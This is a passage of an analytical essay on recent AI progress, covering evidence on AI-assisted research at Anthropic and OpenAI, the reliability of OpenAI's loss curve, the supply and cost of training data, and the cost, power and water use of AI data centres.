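AI-assisted research is the explanation with the largest consequences, because better AI could keep making research faster, whereas a backlog runs out. The best evidence for it is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, for which METR had access to internal data. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the causal claim.

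People can still argue about the capability scores that METR was allowed to publish. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. If so, AI assistance may not be needed to explain the faster progress. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because agents were not good enough then. If AI assistance had doubled the pace of progress a second time, we might expect some company to have sped up about fourfold in total, but each has sped up only once.

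dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and came to a mixed view. Much of the improvement coincides with the arrival of Mythos, which replaced Opus as Anthropic's largest model family. METR had rejected the idea that the data contain only a jump. A jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits them quite well, however. On that reading a larger model supplied part of the acceleration and a faster pace of research supplied the rest. Mythos is also one of the models that McCandlish's statement probably leaves out, so Anthropic's low compute figures don't show that it could have made the jump without a larger run.

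Reinforcement learning can help explain Anthropic's faster progress in capability, but not OpenAI's falling loss, which OpenAI measures before reinforcement learning begins. AI-assisted research could explain both. But if it were the main reason for the sevenfold change at OpenAI, there should also be a clear bend at Anthropic, where METR had found that AI assistance was in use. Anthropic's loss fell at most about twice as fast as before, and the change was smaller still among its released models. Pachocki, who knows what OpenAI's researchers did, writes that an avalanche of AI-made advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which reads more like a forecast than a description of the past year.

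AI probably made a modest contribution, perhaps enough to double the pace of progress at Anthropic. OpenAI's much sharper acceleration probably owes more to the backlog and to larger training runs. Without the compute figures, any split between those two causes is a guess.

### Could the measurement be misleading?

Changing the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can change a model's loss per token without making the model better or worse. If a new tokenizer covers the same code with 10% fewer tokens, each token is harder to predict and the average loss per token rises by about 11%. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it would tend to use fewer tokens, which would hide some real progress in 2024 and make the early years look too flat. It would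 not produce the fall in 2026. For a tokenizer change to do that, a later tokenizer would have to use about 19% more tokens for the same code.

OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out test set is small, and Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact. He also pointed out that newer models train on more code, so a test on code could exaggerate their general improvement. Ivanov tested that on open-weight models and found that losses on code, web pages and other text rose and fell together. This is reassuring about code in general, but less so about one company's private codebase, because only OpenAI could have trained its newer models on files closely related to the test set. There is no published information on whether it did.

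Developers can also change the loss through choices that hardly affect the finished model. Kaplan lists several in arguing against a safety limit based on loss alone. They include how quickly a developer shrinks the adjustments to the model's weights at the end of pretraining, extra training objectives, and a mismatch between the formats of the test and training data. He worried that a company might make its loss look worse to stay within the limit. The same changes could accidentally distort a historical record of losses if OpenAI finished its older models differently from its newer ones.

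The bend in OpenAI's loss is harder to reconcile with capability scores, since Techkoll reports no matching break in the ECI or METR's own index. The acceleration that Epoch AI found in the ECI dates from the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. If pretraining did improve so abruptly, either the benefit had not yet appeared in benchmark scores or something else in OpenAI's training was improving more slowly than before. METR's proposal that models differ in how well they use extra tokens could also explain the mismatch. Still, the fall of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra is about five times the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and the largest known flaw, the tokenizer, would make the fall look smaller. Most of the fall is probably real, but the exact ratio of seven deserves little weight.

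### Plotting loss against compute

Raschka asked for the missing chart of OpenAI's losses plotted against training FLOP instead of release dates. On that chart, a larger run with old methods moves a model further along the existing curve, while a better method puts it below the curve. If GPT-6.2 Astra lay on a line through GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress would have come from more compute. If it had used no more compute than GPT-4.5 and still reached 0.761, the progress would have come from methods and data.

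OpenAI would have to count any continued pretraining and report the loss per character or byte, so that models with different tokenizers could be compared. Anthropic could publish the same chart, which would show which models its statement about 10²⁶ FLOP does not cover.

A better method that an AI agent found in 2026 would look the same as one that a researcher found in 2024 but could not use. To tell them apart, OpenAI would need to publish when its staff found each major improvement, or train a small model with only the methods it knew in early 2025 and compare it with one trained using the current recipe.

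The next releases will provide some evidence even if nobody publishes more. A backlog can be used only once, so if it was the main cause, the loss of OpenAI's models should soon fall more slowly unless its runs keep growing. Anthropic's next large run will provide evidence about the effect of scale. According to 机器之心, Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Nesov expects that run to begin in January 2027 and guesses that it will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five times his figure for Fable 5.

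## Is there enough training data, and what does it cost?

If Anthropic's next pretraining run uses 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, as Nesov guesses, the formula C ≈ 6ND gives a rough idea of how much text it will need, where C is compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, N is D/20, so C ≈ 0.3D², and a hundred times more compute requires ten times more text.

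| Training compute | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Tokens at 100 per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 18 trillion | 41 trillion |
| 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 71 trillion | 158 trillion |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 183 trillion | 408 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 408 trillion | 913 trillion |

The last column is for developers who overtrain fivefold, which means training a smaller model on more text. The table assumes dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Mixture-of-experts models can train on much more text with the same compute. DeepSeek pretrained one such model, the open-weight V4-Pro (2026), on more than 32 trillion tokens. It uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, so pretraining took about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With the same compute, a dense model at 20 tokens per parameter would need less than 6 trillion tokens.

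### How much public text exists

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the supply of training data from the size of the web. In a 2024 revision, they put Google's index at about 250 billion pages, with 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, the source of most open datasets, holds about 130 trillion.

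Much of this text is of little use. The team concluded from earlier filtering experiments that developers could train on 10–40% of it without losing much performance, which leaves roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens. But developers can also train on good text more than once, which the team counted as multiplying the supply by up to five. The two adjustments roughly cancel out, and the paper estimates an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised paper, gives 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

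The largest training datasets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that pace, developers would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, with a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Fivefold overtraining would move the date to 2027, and hundredfold to 2025.

The original 2022 forecast was more pessimistic, with good text running out by 2024. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens of good text, around half from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated collections, which raised the estimate of usable text fivefold. The finding that models can be trained usefully on the same text more than once raised it another two- to fivefold.

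### How the forecast looks in 2026

The estimate of the stock has held up reasonably well, as the pool that Mohri and colleagues considered in 2026 is of the same order of magnitude, at 240 trillion tokens. But demand seems to have grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so DeepSeek's 32 trillion implies growth of about 1.5-fold a year. Starting from 32 trillion, training sets would use up a stock of 300 trillion tokens around 2029 if growth returned to 2.4-fold a year, or around 2032 if it stayed at 1.5-fold. These dates are based on figures from developers who publish their token counts. OpenAI and Anthropic may use far more, though a dense model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP wouldn't need more than 18 trillion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio.

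Villalobos and colleagues estimate that, outside the public web, social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens of text. Using all of it would postpone the shortage by only a year and a half, because demand grows so fast. It would also seriously violate users' privacy, and competing companies control the data. Images add the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens and video about 1,350 trillion, which the researchers consider too little to prevent a shortage.

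### Reading the same text again

The cheapest way to stretch a dataset is to go through it several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to measure what a repeated token is worth. They fitted this formula:

D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. R* sets how quickly repetition loses its value, and the best fit was about 15. With that value, four passes are worth 3.7 times as much as one, 16 passes 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much as one. In one test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens four times, and its final loss was only 0.5% higher than when the same model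 trained once on 178 billion tokens.

By this formula, a 10²⁸ FLOP run that needs 183 trillion tokens could instead use about 49 trillion unique tokens and train on them four times. That is around the bottom of the estimated range for good web text.

With too many passes, a model can overfit, meaning that it starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. The formula can't show this because D′ never falls as R increases, and Muennighoff and colleagues excluded most of the overfitted runs when fitting it. They advised developers with limited text to use extra compute more for additional passes than for a larger model. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) added an overfitting penalty to the scaling law in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* and found that this advice holds only up to a point, after which a larger model is the better use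 of compute.

Computer code can also make up for a shortage of prose. When Muennighoff and colleagues mixed Python programs into the training text, the effect was like doubling the number of tokens, even on tests that involved only ordinary language.

### Much compute, little text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, note that web text grows by about 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. They asked how good a model could get on a fixed amount of text if compute were unlimited. They used 200 million tokens, about a seven-thousandth of Chinchilla's training data.

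With standard methods, the loss got no lower than 3.75, and past a certain size larger models did worse. The team first tried much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorising by shrinking every parameter slightly at each training step. The best setting was up to 30 times the usual one. The loss then kept falling as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. The team also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, since each model learns somewhat different patterns. Combining both methods lowered the estimated limit to 3.17.

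To reach 3.17 with standard methods, a developer would need 5.17 times as much text. But 3.17 is the limit for an infinite number of infinitely large models. The best combination the team trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched standard methods given 3.75 times as much text. Users wouldn't have to run all the models, because the team distilled eight small ones into a single model the same size as each of them and kept 83% of the benefit.

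In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) saved a copy of the model after every two passes through the text, then restarted with larger adjustments so that the next copy would settle somewhere different. They also trained each copy partly on the predictions of the one before. With 1.8 billion parameters, 100 million tokens and 960 passes in total, a weighted average of the copies matched standard training on 12.9 times as much text. Plain averaging with 256 passes achieved most of that gain, matching standard training on about 10 times as much text.

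The largest experiment took about 10²¹ FLOP. The compute required rises with the square of the amount of text if the number of passes and the ratio of parameters to tokens stay the same. Training on DeepSeek's 32 trillion tokens this way would take about 10³² FLOP, more than 100,000 times the upper estimate for GPT-4.5. A frontier developer could therefore use only a mild version of the method on general web text, but the full version is feasible where text is scarce.

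A developer with limited mathematical text might get more from it by averaging the outputs of several models. Kim and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3.2 3B extra training on 4 billion tokens of such text. Eight of these models averaged together scored 40.6% on three tests, against 39.2% for a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens of the collection. The team calls this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. The comparison overstates the gain from the new methods, because the 73-billion-token run used the original settings, and better settings and repeated passes alone raised a single model from 30.6% to 35.8% on the smaller set.

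It is also unclear how well these gains hold up at larger scale. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and predicted that the advantage would persist. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) tested repeated and paraphrased text in models of up to 600 million parameters and found that compute becomes a worse substitute for data as models and datasets grow. The two studies looked at different methods, so they could both be right, but neither tested models close to the size of frontier models.

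### Text written by models

Models can produce text faster than people can. OpenAI's models were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day by early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. The best-known risk of training on such text is model collapse. If each generation of models learns only from the output of the one before, rare facts and phrasings drop out, and the text becomes more uniform and less like human writing.

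Mixing in real text largely prevents this. Kim and colleagues trained a small model on their 200 million real tokens plus text generated by an earlier model of the same size. The new model clearly outperformed the earlier one, even though the earlier one had learned from only the same 200 million tokens. One theory is that the new model in effect averages what it learns from the data with what the earlier model learned. Mandal and colleagues point to another benefit in their own method, in which a copy learns from its predecessor's full set of token probabilities. These show which wrong tokens were nearly right, information that the real text doesn't contain.

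Rewriting real documents is a more common technique. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to rephrase each of 164,000 web documents up to 32 times. Adding the rephrased versions helped as much as having 1.48 times as much real text, and the benefit levelled off at around 32 versions. About 3.7 billion synthetic tokens therefore helped only as much as fewer than 100 million extra real ones. Inserting explanations between the parts of each document worked better, matching the benefit of 1.80 times as much real text with fewer synthetic tokens.

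The Llama model had learned from far more than 200 million tokens, so some of the gain may come from knowledge it passed on, though the team argues that this doesn't explain the whole effect. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, also from 2026, synthetic text based on a small real collection beat plain repetition by 4.1 percentage points, and 3.7 points of that lead remained after fine-tuning. Training and running the model that wrote the text took extra compute.

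Synthetic data works best where a program can check it. A developer can generate millions of solutions to mathematics problems and keep only the correct ones, but there is no comparable test for a history essay. Google DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry, which solves olympiad geometry problems, entirely on synthetic examples.

### What developers pay for

Developers have paid nothing to the writers of most of the text they train on. They have signed licensing agreements mostly with large content owners, such as The Atlantic, Vox Media, Wiley, Reddit and Shutterstock. DeepSeek says its pretraining data consists of public information from the internet and data licensed from third parties. There is no reliable public total for what such licences cost.

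Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026). The settlement doesn't decide whether developers must pay for text they obtained legally. In June 2025, two California judges found that AI companies' training was fair use, which needs no permission, but one of them said that such copying will often be illegal.

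Developers spend more on data made to order. This includes solutions written by experts and practice environments for reinforcement learning, such as a software project with a fault to repair and a program that checks the repair. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, and that Surge AI, a supplier, had more than $1 billion in revenue. Another supplier, Snorkel AI, used to sell tools for labelling data and now sells finished datasets. 姚 (2026) reports in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, in China's Science and Technology Daily, that Snorkel's revenue rose about 18-fold in a year and that investors value the company at more than $3.5 billion.

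In 2024 Epoch AI wrote that leading laboratories spent far more on compute than on data, and that it would expect the reverse if data became the bottleneck. Spending on data has since grown to billions of dollars, but OpenAI was projected to spend about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025. By Epoch's reasoning, data is now a major cost but not yet the main constraint.

### The price of unpaid writing

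Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what developers of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 would have spent if they had paid people to write the text they used for free. They assumed that a person writes 30 words a minute and earns $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. At that rate, a 70,000-word novel costs $150, and a trillion tokens, at 0.8 words per token, cost about $1.7 billion.

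They compared the results with estimates of what each model cost to train, including hardware, energy and, for some models, salaries. The text would have cost more in every case, typically 10 to 1,000 times as much. It would have cost 300 times as much for GPT-4 and 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3. Of ten organisations that had recently trained large models, eight would have owed more than 10% of a year's revenue for the text, including three that would have owed more than a full year's revenue.

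The gap is so large mainly because people write slowly. At 30 words a minute, a person takes 1.6 seconds to write a token. An H100 chip needs about 1.5 thousandths of a second to train a model with 100 billion parameters on that token. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, close to the assumed wage, the writing costs over a thousand times as much as the training.

The gap between the cost of the text and the cost of the chips shrinks for larger models, because each token takes more computation but costs the same to write. At 20 tokens per parameter, the text for a 10²⁶ FLOP run would cost about $31 billion, or 150 times the roughly $0.2 billion for the chips. For a 10²⁸ FLOP run, the text would cost about $310 billion, or 15 times the roughly $21 billion for the chips.

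Kandpal and Raffel deliberately assume low wages and a slow typing speed of 30 words a minute, but even that speed leaves no time for thought, research or revision. At that speed they would have finished their own paper in about two hours, and they report that it took considerably longer. At their rates, the 40 million words of the Encyclopaedia Britannica would cost $85,560. The 15th edition cost $32 million, nearly 400 times as much.

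Some data workers earn only about $1 an hour, and Villalobos and colleagues assume a faster speed of 40 words a minute. Using both numbers cuts the estimate to about a fifth, so the text would still cost 2 to 200 times as much as the training. The labour would therefore be worth more than the compute at any plausible wage and speed.

It is harder to work out from this what developers should pay. People wrote most web pages for other reasons, and many have already earned something from them through salaries, sales or advertising. A developer needs only a copy of the text, and an author can sell many copies. The same text can also train every later model, so counting its full cost against a single training run is somewhat misleading. If text were expensive, developers would buy less of it. Training on a smaller collection four times would cut the bill by almost three-quarters with little loss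 in performance.

Kandpal and Raffel's figure is best read as an estimate of the work that went into the text, and is a poor guide to its market price. Their claim that the text's writers deserve payment doesn't depend on the exact sum. One of their suggestions is a royalty on the revenue a model earns. They also discuss the main objections, which are that people who learn a skill from a blog post don't owe its author part of their salary, and that compulsory payment could leave only the richest companies able to train large models.

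Actual payments are much smaller. At Kandpal and Raffel's rates, $1.5 billion would buy about 0.9 trillion tokens of writing, less than 3% of the text used to train DeepSeek V4-Pro. Developers could not solve a shortage by commissioning new text either. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people writing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, about as much text as Common Crawl holds. Even at $3.85 an hour, their wages would come to about $110 billion.

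### Which skills lack data

General English text doesn't seem to limit the best models yet. When it does run short, developers can keep training larger models on the same text. Epoch AI calculates that with 300 trillion tokens, this would be worth up to about 100 times more compute before the gains level off. That estimate depends on the constants in DeepMind's loss formula. The corrected constants give about 80 times, but the ones first published give only about 8.

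Good text can run short before text in general does. Patel and Han found that better datasets contributed more to efficiency than better model recipes did, so a developer that has used up the best sources may notice the shortage well before 2032.

Other languages have much less text. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) puts Chinese at 1.3% of the web. Based on the estimate for the indexed web, that is about 7 trillion tokens, of which perhaps 1 to 3 trillion would be good enough to train on. The Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. One filtered web collection contains only around 100 million tokens each for Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian. The *q0* experiments used the same amount of text, so developers could afford to use those methods in full for such languages.

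In mathematics and programming, written examples matter less than they used to, because developers can train models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and they can buy or generate many such problems.

The shortage is most serious in fields such as medicine, law and industrial maintenance. 姚 notes that the public web is mostly everyday writing and contains little of the specialist knowledge these fields need. The best records are often private, and checking answers takes experts' time. To help a model identify patients with HER2-positive cancer for clinical trials, specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and Snorkel AI wrote eight rules for classifying medical records and refined them against 3,200 real records that experts had labelled by hand. The model classified 93% of cases correctly. A model for another disease would need its own rules and experts.

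## What do the data centres cost, and how long can they keep growing?

Developers now pay billions for data, but computing still costs them far more. Most of the spending on computing goes into data centres, large buildings full of chips with the power supply and cooling to run them. The biggest ones draw as much electricity as a city. A single training run needs much less, based on what is known about the size of these runs.

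### From FLOP to dollars and megawatts

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level that Anthropic says most of its 2026 models stayed below, would cost about $140 million in chip rental. An H100 chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its peak, so the run would take 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or 69 million chip-hours. Epoch AI uses about $2 an hour as the typical rent for an H100. Finishing in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips. Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, so the run would need about 45 megawatts (MW).

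| Training compute | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | H100s needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | $140 million | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.0 billion | $2.1 billion | 480,000 | 675 MW |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 6.9 billion | $14 billion | 3.2 million | 4,500 MW |

The middle row is Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next large run.

These costs depend heavily on the share of a chip's peak speed that a developer uses. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% for pretraining on the H800, a variant of the H100 with slower memory and connections. It assumes only 5–20% for reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its time generating attempts, which keeps the chips less busy. At 10%, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $560 million instead of $140 million. A FLOP of reinforcement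 learning can therefore cost several times as much as a FLOP of pretraining.

Rents for AI chips rose by around 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but newer chips do more work per dollar and per watt. Analysts therefore often count capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed.

### Why anyone needs a gigawatt

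Colossus 2, xAI's data centre in Tennessee, was due to reach the computing power of 1.1 million H100 chips in July 2026, according to Epoch AI (xAI is now part of SpaceX). At 40% of peak speed, the site could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than three days. In 90 days it could do 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than any outside estimate of the compute used to train a model released so far.

AI companies mostly use their chips for things other than the final training runs of the models they release. Denain and Wu estimate that these runs accounted for 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on serving users. Epoch AI has a similar but more speculative breakdown for Anthropic in 2025.

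| Compute spending | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $5.0 billion | $4.1 billion |
| of which final training runs | about $0.5 billion | not known |
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Total | $6.8 billion | $6.8 billion |

Both columns rely on press reports of figures the companies showed to investors, and OpenAI's figures included a forecast for the last quarter. The OpenAI column leaves out the chips that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Still, the final runs were only about 7% of OpenAI's total.

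Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's R&D compute and 12.3% of Z.ai's. Excluding video models from the final runs lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the R&D total still includes work on video. These companies spent less than a twentieth as much as OpenAI, so heavy spending on experiments isn't limited to the richest developers.

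The breakdown is in dollars. Experiments use chips less efficiently than a well-prepared final run, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher than 10%.

Demand from users may now be driving capacity up fastest. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce was growing 3- to 4-fold a year, while demand seemed to be growing about 10-fold. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of data centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The 45 MW in the example would be just over 2% of the 2025 total.

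### What a training budget used to consist of

The most detailed public account of training costs, *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), stops at the end of 2023. It covers 41 models that were among the ten largest by compute when they came out. Chips outlast a training run, so the team counted only the value the hardware lost during each run, at a rate of about 28% a year. Hardware bought for $800 million is worth about $576 million a year later, and if a three-month training run starts then, the hardware loses about $46 million more in value during the run. Using this method, the team estimated that GPT-4's training run cost $40 million, although the hardware cost $800 million to buy.

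On average, AI chips made up 44% of the cost of a training run, other server components 29%, the network connecting the servers 17% and energy 9%. A broader estimate for four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, also included experiments and the pay of research staff. Staff made up 29–49% of that total, hardware 47–64% and energy 2–6%.

Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model, including experiments, takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run. OpenAI's spending in 2024 implies a factor of about ten. Some of that spending was on research for later products, so the two figures aren't quite comparable, but the older assumption looks too low for the largest developers today.

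The cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). At that rate it would reach $1 billion around the start of 2027, a forecast that may turn out about right. Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next large run, due around then, implies a cost of $2.1 billion at rental prices. Cottier and colleagues found that rental prices gave costs about twice as high as their own method did, so by their method the run would cost roughly $1 billion.

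### The price of a gigawatt

A typical American data centre with 1 GW of computing equipment costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. To combine these figures, Epoch AI converted the purchase price into a yearly charge that covers both wear and the return investors could have earned elsewhere. The yearly charge is 24% of the purchase price for servers and networks, which age quickly, and 13% for the buildings. The total is about $8.5 billion a year, 60% of it for servers. This total depends most on how long the chips are assumed to last, ranging from $13 billion a year if they last three years to $7 billion if they last seven.

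Electricity is a small part of the yearly cost. In the model, the equipment runs at 71% of capacity on average, cooling and other overheads add 14% to its electricity use, and electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The equipment and overheads together use 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $590 million, or 7% of the total. Leaving finished servers without power for six months would waste about $2.5 billion, more than four years of electricity bills. Companies therefore care much more about how soon they can get power than about its price.

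Owning is also cheaper than renting. If Colossus 2 costs as much per megawatt as the typical site, each H100 equivalent costs its owner about 83 cents an hour, less than half the $2 rent. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then cost about $58 million. These figures assume that the owner keeps the chips in use all year.

Published costs per gigawatt differ partly because some figures cover only the power used by servers, while others cover the whole facility's power. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), Epoch AI estimated $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information.

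Loans for Anthropic's data centres provide a check on these estimates. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identified loans of $34.5 billion for slightly more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips and $15.2 billion for buildings with 1.43 GW of capacity. The loans work out to about $45 billion per gigawatt for chips and buildings combined, excluding any money Anthropic's partners put in themselves.

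### The largest sites

In November 2026 the largest AI data centre in operation was Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 had about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824 MW. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI calculates these figures from satellite images of cooling equipment, building permits and company statements, and estimates that four in five are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle's lead in power over Colossus 2 is therefore uncertain, and Colossus 2 has more computing capacity.

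According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Computing capacity has grown faster than power because chips have improved. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing capacity of the leading systems of earlier years doubled every nine months, so the boom has sped up growth somewhat.

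It may be hard to keep doubling the power of the largest data centre every ten months. At that rate, the record would be about 3,600 MW by the second quarter of 2028, when the largest planned site on Epoch AI's list, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW. The list leaves out projects not yet under construction. Companies have taken between one and 3.6 years to get from the start of construction to a gigawatt, so a larger site could still be built in time.

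Some plans have already slipped. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Fairwater to be complete by September 2027 and to cost more than $100 billion. It also expected Colossus 2 to pass 1 GW of total power in February 2026, but in April that site still had only half the chips due by July. Delays of months are rather good for construction projects of this size, but they make it hard to sustain a trend that doubles every ten months.

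### A trillion dollars a year

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026. By Epoch AI's count, these companies' capital spending was $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Total AI investment was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. In the United States, spending on computing infrastructure was 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its share before the boom.

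Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. There are signs that growth has slowed further since, but they are too weak to rule out an ordinary lull between generations of chips.

The two leading developers have grown faster than that. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the rental price in the example, $10 billion would pay for about 70 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

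Anthropic has also disclosed about $895 billion of spending commitments in a securities filing, mostly for computing and infrastructure, Fortune reported in November 2026 in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That sum would take about 22 years to spend at the current rate, but less than three if spending keeps growing fourfold a year.

One deal shows how little we can learn from headline numbers. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years for up to 5 GW of capacity. By Epoch AI's cost model, 5 GW would cost about $42 billion a year, or more than $400 billion over a decade. Amazon's own chips may be cheaper than Nvidia's, but they are unlikely to make the capacity four times cheaper. The gap is probably because most of the capacity arrives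 late in the decade, or because "up to" lets Anthropic take much less than 5 GW.

### Electricity, water and household bills

No agency meters all data centres, so even figures for past electricity use are estimates. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, from the US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, used equipment shipments to estimate that American data centres of every kind consumed 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres worldwide consumed about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's electricity.

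The laboratory projected that American data centres would use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours in 2028, while the agency's main scenario puts worldwide use at about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. The top of the American range is nearly twice the bottom, mostly because nobody knew how many AI chips companies would buy.

AI accounts for only part of these totals. Epoch AI says that AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York State, although one chatbot question uses less electricity than running a microwave oven for ten seconds. Announced capacity tends to overstate consumption because equipment rarely runs at full power. If it runs at 71% of full power on average, as in Epoch AI's model, a site with 1 GW of equipment uses about 7 terawatt-hours a year, or 4% of what all American data centres used in 2023.

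The laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres of water directly in 2023, mostly for cooling, and that the power stations supplying them consumed about twelve times as much. Direct use was about 0.4 litres per kilowatt-hour. At that rate the 1 GW site would use about 7 million litres a day, which is little for a whole country but can be a lot for a small town in a dry climate. Water use varies widely among new AI sites, though, and some cool their chips with water that circulates in a closed loop.

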